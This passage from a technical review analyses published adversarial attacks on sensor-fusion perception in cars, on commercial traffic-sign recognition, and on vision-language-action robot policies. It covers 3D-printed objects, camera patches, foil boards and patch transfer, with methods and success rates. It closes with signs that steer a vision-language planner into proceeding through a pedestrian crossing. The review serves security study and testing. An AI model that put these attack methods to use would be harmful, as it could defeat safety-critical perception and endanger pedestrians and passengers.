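| Patch against the camera | 90% | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| One object against both | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% |

If the system accepts a detection from either sensor, the radar limits the system's miss rate under the patch attack to 9%. That rate rises to 81% if the attacker finds one object that makes each sensor miss 90% of the time, assuming the sensors miss independently.

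The independence assumption matters less in the last row than it seems to, because two sensors that each miss 90% of the time must both miss in 80% to 90% of cases, however their errors are related. When only the camera is under attack, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Testers therefore need to count joint failures most carefully when one sensor still works well.

As with a backup model, a robot that accepts a detection from either sensor will stop for a false object that only one of them reports. Suppose a radar spoofer creates a false object in 90% of frames, and the camera's detector independently reports one at the same place in 1%. The robot reports the false object in about 90% of frames if it accepts either detection and in 0.9% if it requires both.

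With three sensors, the robot can compromise by accepting only what at least two of them detect. The ghost then appears in about 2% of frames. But if the camera is under attack and the other two sensors each miss 10% of the time, the robot misses the pedestrian in 17% of cases. Real systems also weigh confidence scores and past frames, but they still trade false detections against missed ones.

Combining sensors provides redundancy only for quantities that more than one of them measures. A camera is good at identifying an object and its direction, but a single image gives only an indirect estimate of distance. If a forged radar echo makes a real car appear 15 metres closer, the camera still shows a car in that direction and may appear to confirm the false position. Khan and colleagues describe a similar attack on lidar and cameras, the frustum attack, in which the forged lidar data stay consistent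 with the camera image.

### Why a pixel pattern does not become a radio waveform

Transferring an attack to another sensor differs from transferring it between models that share an input. A camera model takes colour values and a radio model takes I/Q samples, so their gradients are with respect to different inputs, and the cosine formula for transfer between models does not apply.

Sahay and colleagues' two modulation classifiers also used different representations, but both received the same waveform, and a reversible Fourier transform converts one representation into the other. No formula converts a photograph of a car into its radar echo, because the photograph depends on colour and lighting, while the echo depends on shape, material and orientation at a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, thousands of times that of visible light. Zhu and colleagues state that the colour pattern on an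 object has no effect on lidar points or radar signals, but they did not measure this.

Some drone detectors apply networks designed for photographs to spectrograms. A tester could add a perturbation computed on photographs to a spectrogram in software, and it might have some effect if the detector shared pretrained layers with the network used to compute the perturbation. An attacker would still have to find a waveform that produces the same pattern in the spectrogram.

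None of the five studies compared in this section shows direct transfer, in which a perturbation computed on a camera model also misleads a radio model. In Khan and colleagues' table of 48 studies, the only multi-sensor attack that includes radar is by Zhu and colleagues, who designed it to target each sensor.

Zhu and colleagues simulated an earlier attack, which uses a printed object on a car's roof to try to hide the car from camera and lidar, and added a simulated radar to the system under attack. With the object in place, the camera's detector found the car in 1 of 100 scenes and the lidar's in 51, but the radar found it in all 100. The attack therefore never succeeded against a system that needed only one sensor to detect the car.

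An attacker can also corrupt the fused estimate by placing one physical object in the scene that disturbs every sensor, or by attacking a single sensor if the fused model depends mainly on it.

### One object for camera and lidar

Cao and colleagues' attack, MSF-ADV, changes the shape of a physical object to affect both camera and lidar. Moving part of the object's surface changes the lidar points it returns and the pixels it covers. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects lidar, and a laser aimed at a lidar had no proven effect on camera-based detectors in driving.

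The attacker starts with a triangle-mesh model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. The optimisation moves each corner of the mesh by up to 2 centimetres along each axis. At every step, it simulates the camera image and lidar points that the current shape would produce, runs both detectors, and adjusts the shape to lower the confidence of both. It averages over rotations and positions of the object, as in expectation over transformation. The attacker then 3D-prints the result.

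Lidar processing makes the gradients hard to compute. The software sorts points into cells and calculates features such as the average height in each. A feature changes abruptly when a point crosses a cell boundary, but elsewhere a small movement often changes nothing, so the gradient is of little use. Cao and colleagues replaced the sharp boundary with a smooth approximation. A genetic algorithm, which searches by trial and selection without gradients, succeeded only 9% of the time under the same limit on movement.

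The tests covered four pairings of a lidar model and a camera model, taken from Apollo and Autoware, in 100 scenes from recordings of real driving. An attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. The altered cones and benches succeeded every time, and a toy car large enough for a child to ride in succeeded in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random changes of shape, similar in average size to the designed ones, served as the equivalent of the random-noise control. They succeeded in 8% of scenes, which shows that the design of the shape mattered.

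The physical evidence is more fragmented. Cao and colleagues drove a lidar-equipped vehicle around a 75-centimetre printed cube. Apollo's older lidar model detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested camera and lidar together on a miniature road at a scale of 1 to 6.67. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at one. At full scale, those positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors.

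In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. No test combined a full-size object, a real camera, a real lidar and a moving car.

The attack transferred fairly well between models. Toy cars designed for one pairing of camera and lidar models fooled the other pairings about 75% of the time. However, each pairing shared its camera or lidar model with two of the other three, so the average probably overstates success against an unfamiliar system. Cao and colleagues did not test learned fusion or radar. They suggest that adding radar might make the attack harder, but warn that changes in shape could affect radar too.

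### A patch against the camera alone

MSF-ADV needs large 3D prints and has to mislead both detectors. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a printed patch that changes only the camera image could defeat a learned fusion model. Such a model seems a poor target for a camera-only attack, because lidar supplies most of its accuracy and lidar-only detectors clearly outperform camera-only ones.

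Their method begins by finding which parts of the image the fused model is most sensitive to. It solves

$$\min_{p,\,M} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(x \odot (1-M) + p \odot M,\; l\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{mask}}(M)$$

where x is the camera image, l is the unaltered lidar data and p is a set of replacement pixels. The mask M has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, which sets how far p replaces the original, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The adversarial loss falls as the detection scores fall, and the mask loss falls as the mask shrinks. λ sets the balance between them. The optimisation therefore keeps the mask bright only where replacing pixels does the most damage.

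Cheng and colleagues applied this to six camera-lidar models. In four, the sensitive areas were mostly the objects themselves. In the other two, both called BEVFusion but built by different teams, the whole image was sensitive, including the road. The sensitive areas determine where an attacker should put a patch. The table shows results for patches on the road, measured by mean average precision over all objects, and for patches on a particular object, measured by the model's confidence score for that object.

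| Model | Patch on the road: average precision | Patch on the object: confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
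| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

A patch on the road impaired only the two BEVFusion models. Against them it acted as a universal perturbation, because it suppressed detection of objects that were absent when the attacker computed the patch. But the patch was specific to one place, and its optimisation assumed a stationary vehicle, such as a car waiting at a junction.

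Patches on the object worked against all six fusion models, reducing its confidence score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average without affecting the detection of other objects. The score fell by 69% to 89% in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only model, so lidar data that still contained a solid object gave only modest protection, and almost none in TransFusion. An object with a low score may still be detected, depending on the detection threshold, which these averages do not take into account.

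For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed volunteers on a closed road, with and without a printed patch. In 30 recorded frames, they replaced the front camera's images with these photographs, matching the pedestrians' positions, and kept the original lidar data. The average score for three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217 with the patch. The patch therefore still worked after being printed and photographed, but no real lidar ever scanned it. This probably matters little for a thin sheet of paper and more for a rigid board.

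This is the second way the redundancy argument fails. The lidar still provided correct information that another fusion method could have used, but the trained networks did not use it.

### One object for lidar, camera and radar

Zhu and colleagues extended physical attacks to radar, using a piece of cardboard with a colour patch and a layer of metal foil. Smooth metal reflects radar waves like a mirror, so a tilted sheet in front of a car blocks part of the car's echo and reflects the signal away from the radar. If the remaining echo falls below the detection threshold, the radar does not detect the car. MadRadar achieves the same result by transmitting energy that raises the threshold, whereas the foil needs no transmitter or synchronisation.

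The board carries three attack designs, one for each sensor. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues varied one property of the boards at a time and measured how much each detector's confidence changed. Changing the orientation shifted the radar's confidence by 0.65 on average, compared with 0.12 for the camera and 0.15 for the lidar. Colour affected the camera's confidence. Changing the location shifted confidence by between 0.81 and 0.94 for all three. No single pattern misleads both the camera and the radar, so the attack is not an example of direct transfer between them.

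The algorithm first chooses where to place the boards, because location affects all three sensors. It searches for positions where the boards produce misleading lidar points, cover image areas that the camera model is sensitive to, and block the parts of the car that return the strongest radar echo. It then adjusts the boards' colour and angle by gradient descent and removes pieces that contribute little. The attacker needs white-box access to the victim's perception models, plus simulated or recorded data from the chosen road.

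The team tested the attack with a real car carrying a lidar, a camera and a 77-gigahertz radar. In two places, the car approached a parked sedan from 30 metres to 5 metres away. Two drones near the sedan held two boards with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre. Without the boards, the three detectors found the sedan in 97% to 100% of 343 frames. With the boards, the lidar detector found it in 4% of 351 frames, the camera detector in 7% and the radar detector in none.

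The team counted the sedan as detected if any sensor found it, which is the most cautious rule, but all three sensors still missed it in 90% of frames. Independent errors would give a similar figure of 89%, the product of the three miss rates. As in the earlier example, dependence between the errors hardly matters when every sensor misses nearly all the time.

Beyond 15 metres, no sensor detected the sedan. Between 10 and 5 metres, at least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames. Zhu and colleagues point out that a tracker may discard such isolated detections as false alarms, so a system that accepts a detection from any sensor can still lose the object during tracking.

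The attack also worked without drones, with the boards disguised as an advertisement and part of a roof sign on the target car. Lidar detected the car in 6% of 138 frames, the camera in 1% and radar in none. In the drone version, recall stayed near 10% when the boards were 15 centimetres out of place or 12 degrees off their angle, and when the car approached at 5 to 20 miles per hour.

The road tests compared the boards only with having no boards, so they can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of hanging foil-covered cardboard near a car. A simulation of 100 scenes partly addresses this. Boards in chosen places hid the car from all three sensors in 94% of scenes, compared with 1% for boards in random places with optimised colours and angles.

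The foil, like radar-absorbing material, removes part of the true echo. Retraining the camera and lidar networks might restore their detections, but it would not recover the missing part of the echo.

### Which sensor a fused model depends on

Zhu and colleagues then used their boards to measure how much each fusion model depends on each sensor. They changed the boards' location, colour or angle one at a time and attributed the resulting change in the fused confidence to lidar, camera or radar respectively. They scaled the three numbers to add up to 1.

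| Model | Type of fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Decision-level | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | not used |
| RadarNet | Feature-level | 0.90 | not used | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion | Feature-level | not used | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

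The decision-level method depends about equally on its three sensors, while every other model depends mostly on one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that decision-level fusion is more robust because an attack on only some of the sensors may not change its result. However, their attack on all three sensors succeeded against it.

Attributing the whole effect of location to lidar probably inflates lidar's share, because location affected the camera and radar at least as much in Zhu and colleagues' own measurements. A low share also doesn't mean that a sensor is safe, since the share measures only what their boards could do through that sensor, and a different attack can do more. BEVFusion has a camera share of only 0.19, yet Cheng and colleagues cut the average precision of both models named BEVFusion by more than a third using camera patches alone.

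### Blurred cameras and missing radar points

Zhou and colleagues' study is the most directly relevant to robots with a camera and a radar. They tested five fusion models on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate the distance to every point in the image. The team corrupted one sensor at a time.

The eight camera corruptions, all applied in software, were three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs like those an attacker can cause by disturbing image stabilisation, and the distortion from an extra lens. The three radar corruptions falsified the distance of points by 50% to 200%, added ghost points amounting to 10% to 50% of the originals, or removed 30% to 70% of the points. The table compares a medium vertical motion blur with the heaviest removal of radar points. It shows mean average precision for the detectors (higher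 is better) and average error for the distance models (lower is better).

| Model | Camera blurred | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|
| CRN (detection) | 0.473 → 0.361 (−24%) | 0.575 → 0.559 (−3%) |
| RADIANT (detection) | 0.363 → 0.272 (−25%) | 0.380 → 0.370 (−3%) |
| RC-PDA (distance error) | 0.831 → 1.750 (+111%) | 0.884 → 0.920 (+4%) |
| Cam&mmWave (distance error) | 2.037 → 10.029 (+392%) | 2.037 → 2.091 (+3%) |
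| DORN (distance error) | 2.384 → 8.261 (+247%) | 2.258 → 2.307 (+2%) |

Blurring the camera images degraded every model far more than removing radar points did. Other radar corruptions had somewhat larger effects than removing points. For example, falsifying distances by 200% lowered CRN's average precision by 8% and raised RC-PDA's error by 21%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the way these models use radar. Radar points are sparse, and the models filter them heavily. The detectors commonly form candidate objects from the camera image first, keep only the radar points that match a candidate, and give doubtful points little weight. This discards many corrupted points, but it also means that a radar echo from a pedestrian may count for little if the camera model has not already proposed a candidate there. The filtering probably explains both why bad radar data has little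 effect and why good radar data cannot make up for a blurred camera image.

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. Four of the five models have different clean scores in the camera and radar tests, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain why. CRN scored 0.473 without an attack in one set of tests and 0.575 in the other, a difference nearly as large as the drop caused by the blur. Each drop is therefore meaningful only relative to the clean score from the same set of tests. The paper also lists two sets of blur results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the set with the lower clean error.

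The camera tests may understate the damage from blur because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images. Under almost every kind of strong blur, RADIANT's score levelled off near 0.27 and CRN's near 0.35, as would happen if the front view had become useless and the remaining correct detections came from the vehicle's other cameras.

A greater limitation is that neither corruption was optimised against the models, so a designed attack on radar could do more damage than this result shows. The comparison also does not establish that radar is the safer sensor, because a medium blur and the loss of 70% of the radar points have no common scale, unlike two perturbations with the same power.

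The result also depends on the choice of models. According to Zhou and colleagues' own analysis, all five rely mainly on the camera. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, RRPN and LFusion relied mainly on radar, so an attacker who hid an object from the radar could do much more damage to them. A cascade that begins with radar would classify the road as empty if the object's echo were missing.

Average precision over a whole dataset can also hide a local failure. Suppose a pedestrian produces three radar points. If 70% of all points are removed at random, at least one of the three survives in about two-thirds of cases. An attacker using the spoofing methods described earlier would instead remove only those three. A robot that depended on them could miss the pedestrian every time, while its average precision over thousands of other objects barely changed.

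## From a perception error to a wrong movement

A detector can miss a pedestrian at a critical moment and still score well on average, and a car can stop in time even if its detector fails in most frames. In a modular driving system, the detector's output passes through a tracker, a predictor and a planner before it affects the brakes, and each can correct an error or enlarge it. An attack computed against the detector therefore causes harm only if it also changes how the car drives. Robots whose models turn images directly into movements have fewer steps at which an error can be corrected.

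### How long an attack has to last

Suppose a tracker drops an object after ten consecutive frames without a detection, and a patch makes the detector miss a pedestrian in 90% of frames. If misses were independent across frames, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given run would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That probability would be about 90% at a miss rate of 99%, and about 0.1% at a miss rate of 50%.

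Any run of ten consecutive misses is enough for the attacker. If frames are independent and the miss rate is p, the average wait for the first such run is (1 − p¹⁰) / ((1 − p) p¹⁰) frames. At a 90% miss rate, this is about 19 frames, or two-thirds of a second at 30 frames a second. At 50%, it is about 2,000 frames, or more than a minute, and the car would normally have passed the pedestrian by then.

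Frames are not independent, however. Suppose the patch fails in every tenth frame. The miss rate is 90%, but the tracker never drops the pedestrian, because that takes ten misses in a row and no run is longer than nine. If the patch instead works throughout 90% of approaches and never in the rest, the miss rate is again 90%, but the tracker loses the pedestrian in 90% of approaches. At a miss rate of 99%, the probability that all ten frames in a given run are missed lies between 90% and 99%, however the frames depend on one another. At lower miss rates, a tester needs to record the longest run of misses in each approach as well as the average miss rate.

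### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones to see which attacks could change how a vehicle moves. For each attack, they drew a graph that leads from the sensor through the vehicle's software to a collision, sudden braking or a broken traffic rule. Each step depends on conditions, such as how precisely the attacker controls the error and how many frames it lasts. Two experts drew every graph separately and settled their differences, so the graphs are informed judgements rather than measurements.

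As in the tracker example, the survey finds that attacks that remove an object have to work in frame after frame. Attacks that create an object also have to last for several frames before the vehicle brakes for it. The survey also confirms that researchers rarely test complete systems. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that it analyses, only 4 were tested against sensor fusion.

One of the graphs shows how the software that runs after detection can help an attacker. To make a car brake hard for a false vehicle, the attacker could forge lidar points a few metres ahead of the car, but modern sensors make it difficult to forge an object closer than 5 metres. A vehicle further away is easier to forge. If it appears to move towards the car's path, the tracker estimates its speed, the predictor extends its movement into the future, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision that the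 forged points alone would not have indicated.

For example, suppose an attack shifts the detected position of a parked car a further 10 centimetres towards the road in each frame, at 10 frames a second. After six frames, the error is only 60 centimetres, but the tracker now estimates that the car is moving at 1 metre per second, and a three-second prediction puts it another 3 metres into the road. The main difficulty for the attacker is keeping the error consistent across frames. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that one attack on trajectory prediction was much harder to sustain over six frames than to achieve in one.

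In one physical demonstration, objects placed around a parked car caused lidar errors, and a vehicle braked hard to give way to the parked car. Some attacks need no perception error, because ordinary objects in carefully chosen places can make an overcautious planner brake or take a detour.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, put more weight on amplification. They argue that small errors compound as a robot perceives, decides and acts, partly because software rarely passes its uncertainty from one stage to the next. A robot may then act decisively on a doubtful estimate when it should slow down or look again. They base this argument on the structure of such systems and do not measure how often errors grow. The argument is compatible with trackers that filter errors, because a tracker removes only brief or inconsistent ones. An error that keeps pointing the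 same way looks like real movement and passes through.

### Stickers against commercial cars

Traffic-sign recognition allows a direct comparison between models and products because many cars on the road already have it. A camera behind the windscreen reads the signs, the car displays them to the driver, and some cars also react to them automatically. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four unnamed car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that their sample represents at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023.

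The team focused on stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and chose attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They computed the stickers on public surrogate models, with no knowledge of the cars' own software. To check their reproductions of the attacks, they first repeated the original tests. One attack scored 60.5% against a published 63.5%, another 84.5% against 60.5%, and the third 98.7% against 98.8%. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

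The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. For one of the two successful combinations, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. A low average over many products is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any one of them.

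Wang and colleagues found that the failures are likely due in part to how commercial systems handle a sign after detecting it. An ordinary tracker drops an object within a few seconds, but these systems store the sign's type and position until the car has passed it, even if the car waits for a long time. The team calls this spatial memorisation. Because of this, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once.

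The table shows how much this matters in a simplified case where the system has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A majority vote misses a real sign if at least six detections fail. The 72.5% row uses a result from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, in which posters hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in that share of outdoor frames.

| Success at each chance | Hide a sign from a majority vote | Hide a sign from a system with memory | Create a false sign in a system with memory |
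|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 72.5% | 89% | 4% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The posters would defeat a majority vote most of the time but almost always fail against a system with memory. In practice, the attack's successes are not independent of one another, which brings the last two columns closer together. Their order cannot reverse, because an attack that succeeds every time has also succeeded at least once. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result and calculate that the gap in success rates between hiding and creating a sign can exceed 93 percentage points.

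They then recalculated the results of earlier attacks on academic models with memory included. The success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% as originally reported to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had white-box access. One kind of attack improvement that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only about 1.

The road tests alone cannot separate the effect of memory from that of poor transfer to unfamiliar models, and Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor. The recalculation isolates memory better because it assumes a white-box attacker, who has no transfer problem. It shows that memory could be enough to defeat several of these attacks, although it used academic models and was not tested on a car.

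These tests also did not measure movement. The team counted a hiding attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign. An attentive driver may still stop, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider a missed sign dangerous only in some situations and only when the vehicle has no map data showing the sign.

### From an image straight to a movement

An attack on a vision-language-action model does not have to make a tracker lose an object, and the model has no planner that could overrule an error. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, OpenVLA. Like the LLaVA design described earlier, it begins with a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language model. OpenVLA combines features from two pretrained vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and its language model also receives an instruction, such as a request to put a bowl on a plate. Where LLaVA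 would write an answer, OpenVLA uses a final component, the action head, to produce a command for the arm. The command is typically seven numbers that specify the hand's change in position and rotation and control the gripper.

The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Robotics researchers call a model that chooses movements this way a policy. Policies differ mainly in how they produce movements. OpenVLA produces them as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words, while π0 generates a continuous sequence of movements.

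A patch on a table stays in view throughout the task, so it causes the repeated errors that attacks on driving systems struggle to sustain. No later component compares the robot's command with a list of detected objects. The robot gets a new image after moving, so it has a chance to correct a small mistake. Lu and colleagues add that smoothing the arm's path and some slack in the mechanics can partly compensate for wrong commands on a real robot.

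Most tests of these attacks use LIBERO, a robot arm simulator with four groups of ten household tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The tasks in Long have more steps. The tests are closed-loop, meaning each movement changes what the robot's cameras record next, and they measure how often the robot completes its task.

### The first patches against robot policies

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025) introduced the patches that later papers use for comparison. Its attacks compute the loss on the final command. Some push the command as far as possible from the correct one, and others push it towards a value the attacker chose.

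Lu and colleagues repeated these attacks on OpenVLA in LIBERO. Without a patch, the robot completed 76.5% of tasks on average. With a patch of random noise it completed 71.7%, and with the strongest optimised patch it completed none. Success also fell to zero when the attacker optimised that patch on photographs of real robots instead of simulated images. Random noise covering the same area lowered success by only about 5 percentage points, so the patch's design caused nearly all the damage.

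The attacks are much weaker against policies other than the one they were computed on. Policies encode movements differently, and a patch that distorts one model's command can depend on details of that encoding. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VLA-Hijack* on three policies, OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, each with four versions, one for each group of LIBERO tasks. They computed the patches on one version of OpenVLA and tested them on the other eleven models. The best of the 2025 attacks produced an average failure rate of 37.53%.

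That average combines very different results. The attack transferred very well to close relatives of the surrogate, making the robot fail in 96% of attempts on the three other versions of OpenVLA. It hardly transferred to other designs. On the eight versions of UniVLA and CronusVLA, the robot failed in about 16% of attempts, compared with about 8% with a patch of random noise.

### Attacking features instead of commands

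Lu and colleagues' own attack, UPA-RFAS, aims at an earlier stage, the features that leave the encoder and projection layer. Their argument for why this should transfer is partly mathematical. Let Δz be the change that a patch makes to the surrogate's features and Δg the change that it makes to the victim's. If the victim's features are a linear function A of the surrogate's, plus an error whose change the patch can alter by at most ε, then

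$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2 - \varepsilon$$

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch or shrink a vector. If this factor is reasonably large and ε is small, any large change to the surrogate's features forces a change in the victim's.

The premise is only partly true of real policies. In the team's measurements, a linear function explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. The two sets of features also correlated almost perfectly along their leading directions, but the smallest stretching factor depends on the worst direction. If that factor is close to zero, the inequality guarantees almost nothing. The inequality also applies only to features, and a change in features does not always change the movement.

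The attack optimises one square patch, covering about 5% of the image, while placing it at random positions and angles. The optimisation pushes the patched image's features away from those of the clean image, draws the language model's attention to the patch, and makes the patch's features resemble those of words for actions and directions. During optimisation, the attack also adds a faint perturbation that counteracts the patch, so that the patch has to rely on changes that are harder to undo.

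The team optimised the patches on two versions of OpenVLA, one trained on real photographs and one on simulated images. All the victim models in the table ran in simulation. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster, retrained version of OpenVLA, while π0 has a different base model, training data and action head. The table shows average task success, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Victim | No patch | Best earlier patch, from simulated images | UPA-RFAS, from simulated images | Best earlier patch, from real images | UPA-RFAS, from real images |
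|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98% | 41% | 6% | 65% | 40% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97% | 61% | 44% | 85% | 62% |
| π0 | 92% | 89% | 86% | 89% | 84% |

The new patch did far more damage to OpenVLA-OFT than the earlier ones did, but it lowered π0's success by only 6 to 8.5 percentage points. Each average rests on 400 attempts, so the 2.5-point advantage over the best earlier patch from simulated images could easily be due to chance. The results fit the expectation that attacks transfer best between systems with a shared encoder, but π0 differs from the surrogate in too many other ways to show that the encoder is the cause.

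Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the terms that push features apart, OpenVLA-OFT's task success rate rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing the attention term, the word-matching term or the opposing perturbation changed it by at most 2 percentage points, so most of the transfer came from the attack on the features. Larger patches were also more effective. OpenVLA-OFT completed 80% of tasks when the patch covered 3% of the image and 21% when it covered 10%.

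The transfer tests did not include a random-noise patch. The team also tested a printed patch with a real robot on three kinds of task, and the robot failed in all of the few recorded attempts. The team reports no control patch, so part of the effect could come from placing any unfamiliar object in the scene.

### Imitating the robot's arm

Fu and colleagues note that the 2025 patches often resemble a robot's arm or gripper, although nobody designed the optimisation to produce robot shapes. They infer that a policy first has to locate its own arm in the image, and that a patch resembling an arm disrupts this step. Their attack weakens the features of the real arm, concentrating on the regions where the encoder's attention is highest. It also makes the features inside the patch resemble those of an arm, by alternately matching them to words such as "gripper" and to features taken from pictures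 of the actual robot.

The table shows the average failure rate for each family of policies, so here a higher number means a stronger attack. The averages exclude the surrogate, the Spatial version of OpenVLA. Each model made 500 attempts in simulation.

| Patch | OpenVLA (3 versions) | UniVLA (4 versions) | CronusVLA (4 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 5% | 8% |
| Random noise | 34% | 7% | 10% |
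| Picture of a robot arm | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| Strongest 2025 attack | 96% | 18% | 13% |
| VLA-Hijack | 100% | 74% | 21% |

VLA-Hijack raised the overall average on the eleven unfamiliar models from 37.53% to 61.64%, but most of the gain came from UniVLA. On CronusVLA, the robot still completed nearly four-fifths of its tasks, so a single average is again misleading about each family.

The team also computed patches on photographs of real robots and tested them in simulation. The 2025 attacks caused average failure rates of 18% to 21%, little more than the 16% for random noise and less than the 23% for a plain picture of an arm. VLA-Hijack averaged 64%. This transfer from real images to simulated ones resembles the problem a physical attacker faces, but in the opposite direction. Nobody printed a patch or moved a real arm in these tests.

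Lu and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same resemblance. They think earlier patches that look like grippers transfer poorly because they have overfitted to the surrogate's robot, and that a good patch should avoid imitating objects. Fu and colleagues consider the arm the feature that policies share. Their ablation offers some support, because the attack's performance dropped almost to the level of the older methods once they stopped suppressing the real arm's features. Yet a picture of an arm worked no better than noise against CronusVLA, so policies appear to differ in how much they depend on the arm's appearance. The two teams attacked different policies, and neither tested the other's patch.

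### Placing a patch under the target object

In the most recent of these attacks, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026, *One Patch, Many Policies*) test how much the patch's position matters. They place a flat, 25-centimetre square patch on the surface beneath an object that the robot has to handle. They simulate how the patch would appear to both of the robot's cameras, including which parts the object and the arm cover. They then optimise the patch to maximise the difference between the clean and patched values in the last internal layer before the policy outputs a movement.

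The surrogate, FastWAM, is a world-action model, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. Two of the victims, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are also world-action models, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are vision-language-action models. Each policy made 400 attempts in simulation with each patch, and the table shows average task success. The "best earlier patch" is the strongest of four other attacks, which Liu and colleagues adapted to FastWAM and placed in the same positions.

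| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Best earlier patch | Liu and colleagues' patch (cosine version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 96% | 62% | 36% | 33% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 56% | 37% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 45% | 39% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 55% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 35% | 26% |

Learning to predict the scene did not protect the world-action models, whose success rates fell about as much as those of the other two policies. TAPDreamer, a 2026 attack designed for world-action models, was one of the four attacks that Liu and colleagues adapted. It reduced LaWAM's success rate to 89% and Cosmos Policy's to 82%, barely below their rates with a random patch.

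The random patch lowered FastWAM's performance by 33 percentage points, compared with 63 for the optimised patch, so more than half of the apparent white-box effect required no optimisation. For OpenVLA-OFT, the random patch lowered performance by about 9 points, compared with 46 for the optimised patch.

The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern, and sometimes more. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to three other places on the table, away from the target object, FastWAM's success rate rose from 33% to between 73% and 86%, higher than the 62% it achieved with a random patch under the object. The other victim models also recovered substantially. Placement may explain why π0 seemed so resistant in Lu and colleagues' tests, where it still completed 86% of tasks with their patch present. They had placed patches where they would not cover objects. With the patch under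 the target object, even a random pattern reduced π0's success rate to 76%, and Liu and colleagues' adapted version of UPA-RFAS reduced it to 49%. The two studies also used different surrogate models and patch sizes, so placement is not the only possible explanation.

Moving the patch also lets the attacker choose which object the robot will fail to handle. In six tasks with two movable objects, the team placed the same patch under the second object. Across all five policies, the robot completed only 7 of 300 attempts. In 265 of the 293 failures, it had handled the first object correctly. This is good but incomplete evidence that the attacker can control the target, because the test included no random patch and the robot may tend to handle the first object before it reaches the patch anyway.

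Liu and colleagues also printed two versions of the patch and report that both disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials. All the numerical evidence for the three transferable attacks therefore comes from simulation.

### Signs that the robot reads as orders

An attacker can also steer an agent by placing a readable sign in the scene. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) uses such signs to attack agents in which a large vision-language model chooses the plan. In one example, the model correctly decides that an autonomous car should stop for pedestrians at a crossing, but decides that it should proceed when a suitable sign is present.

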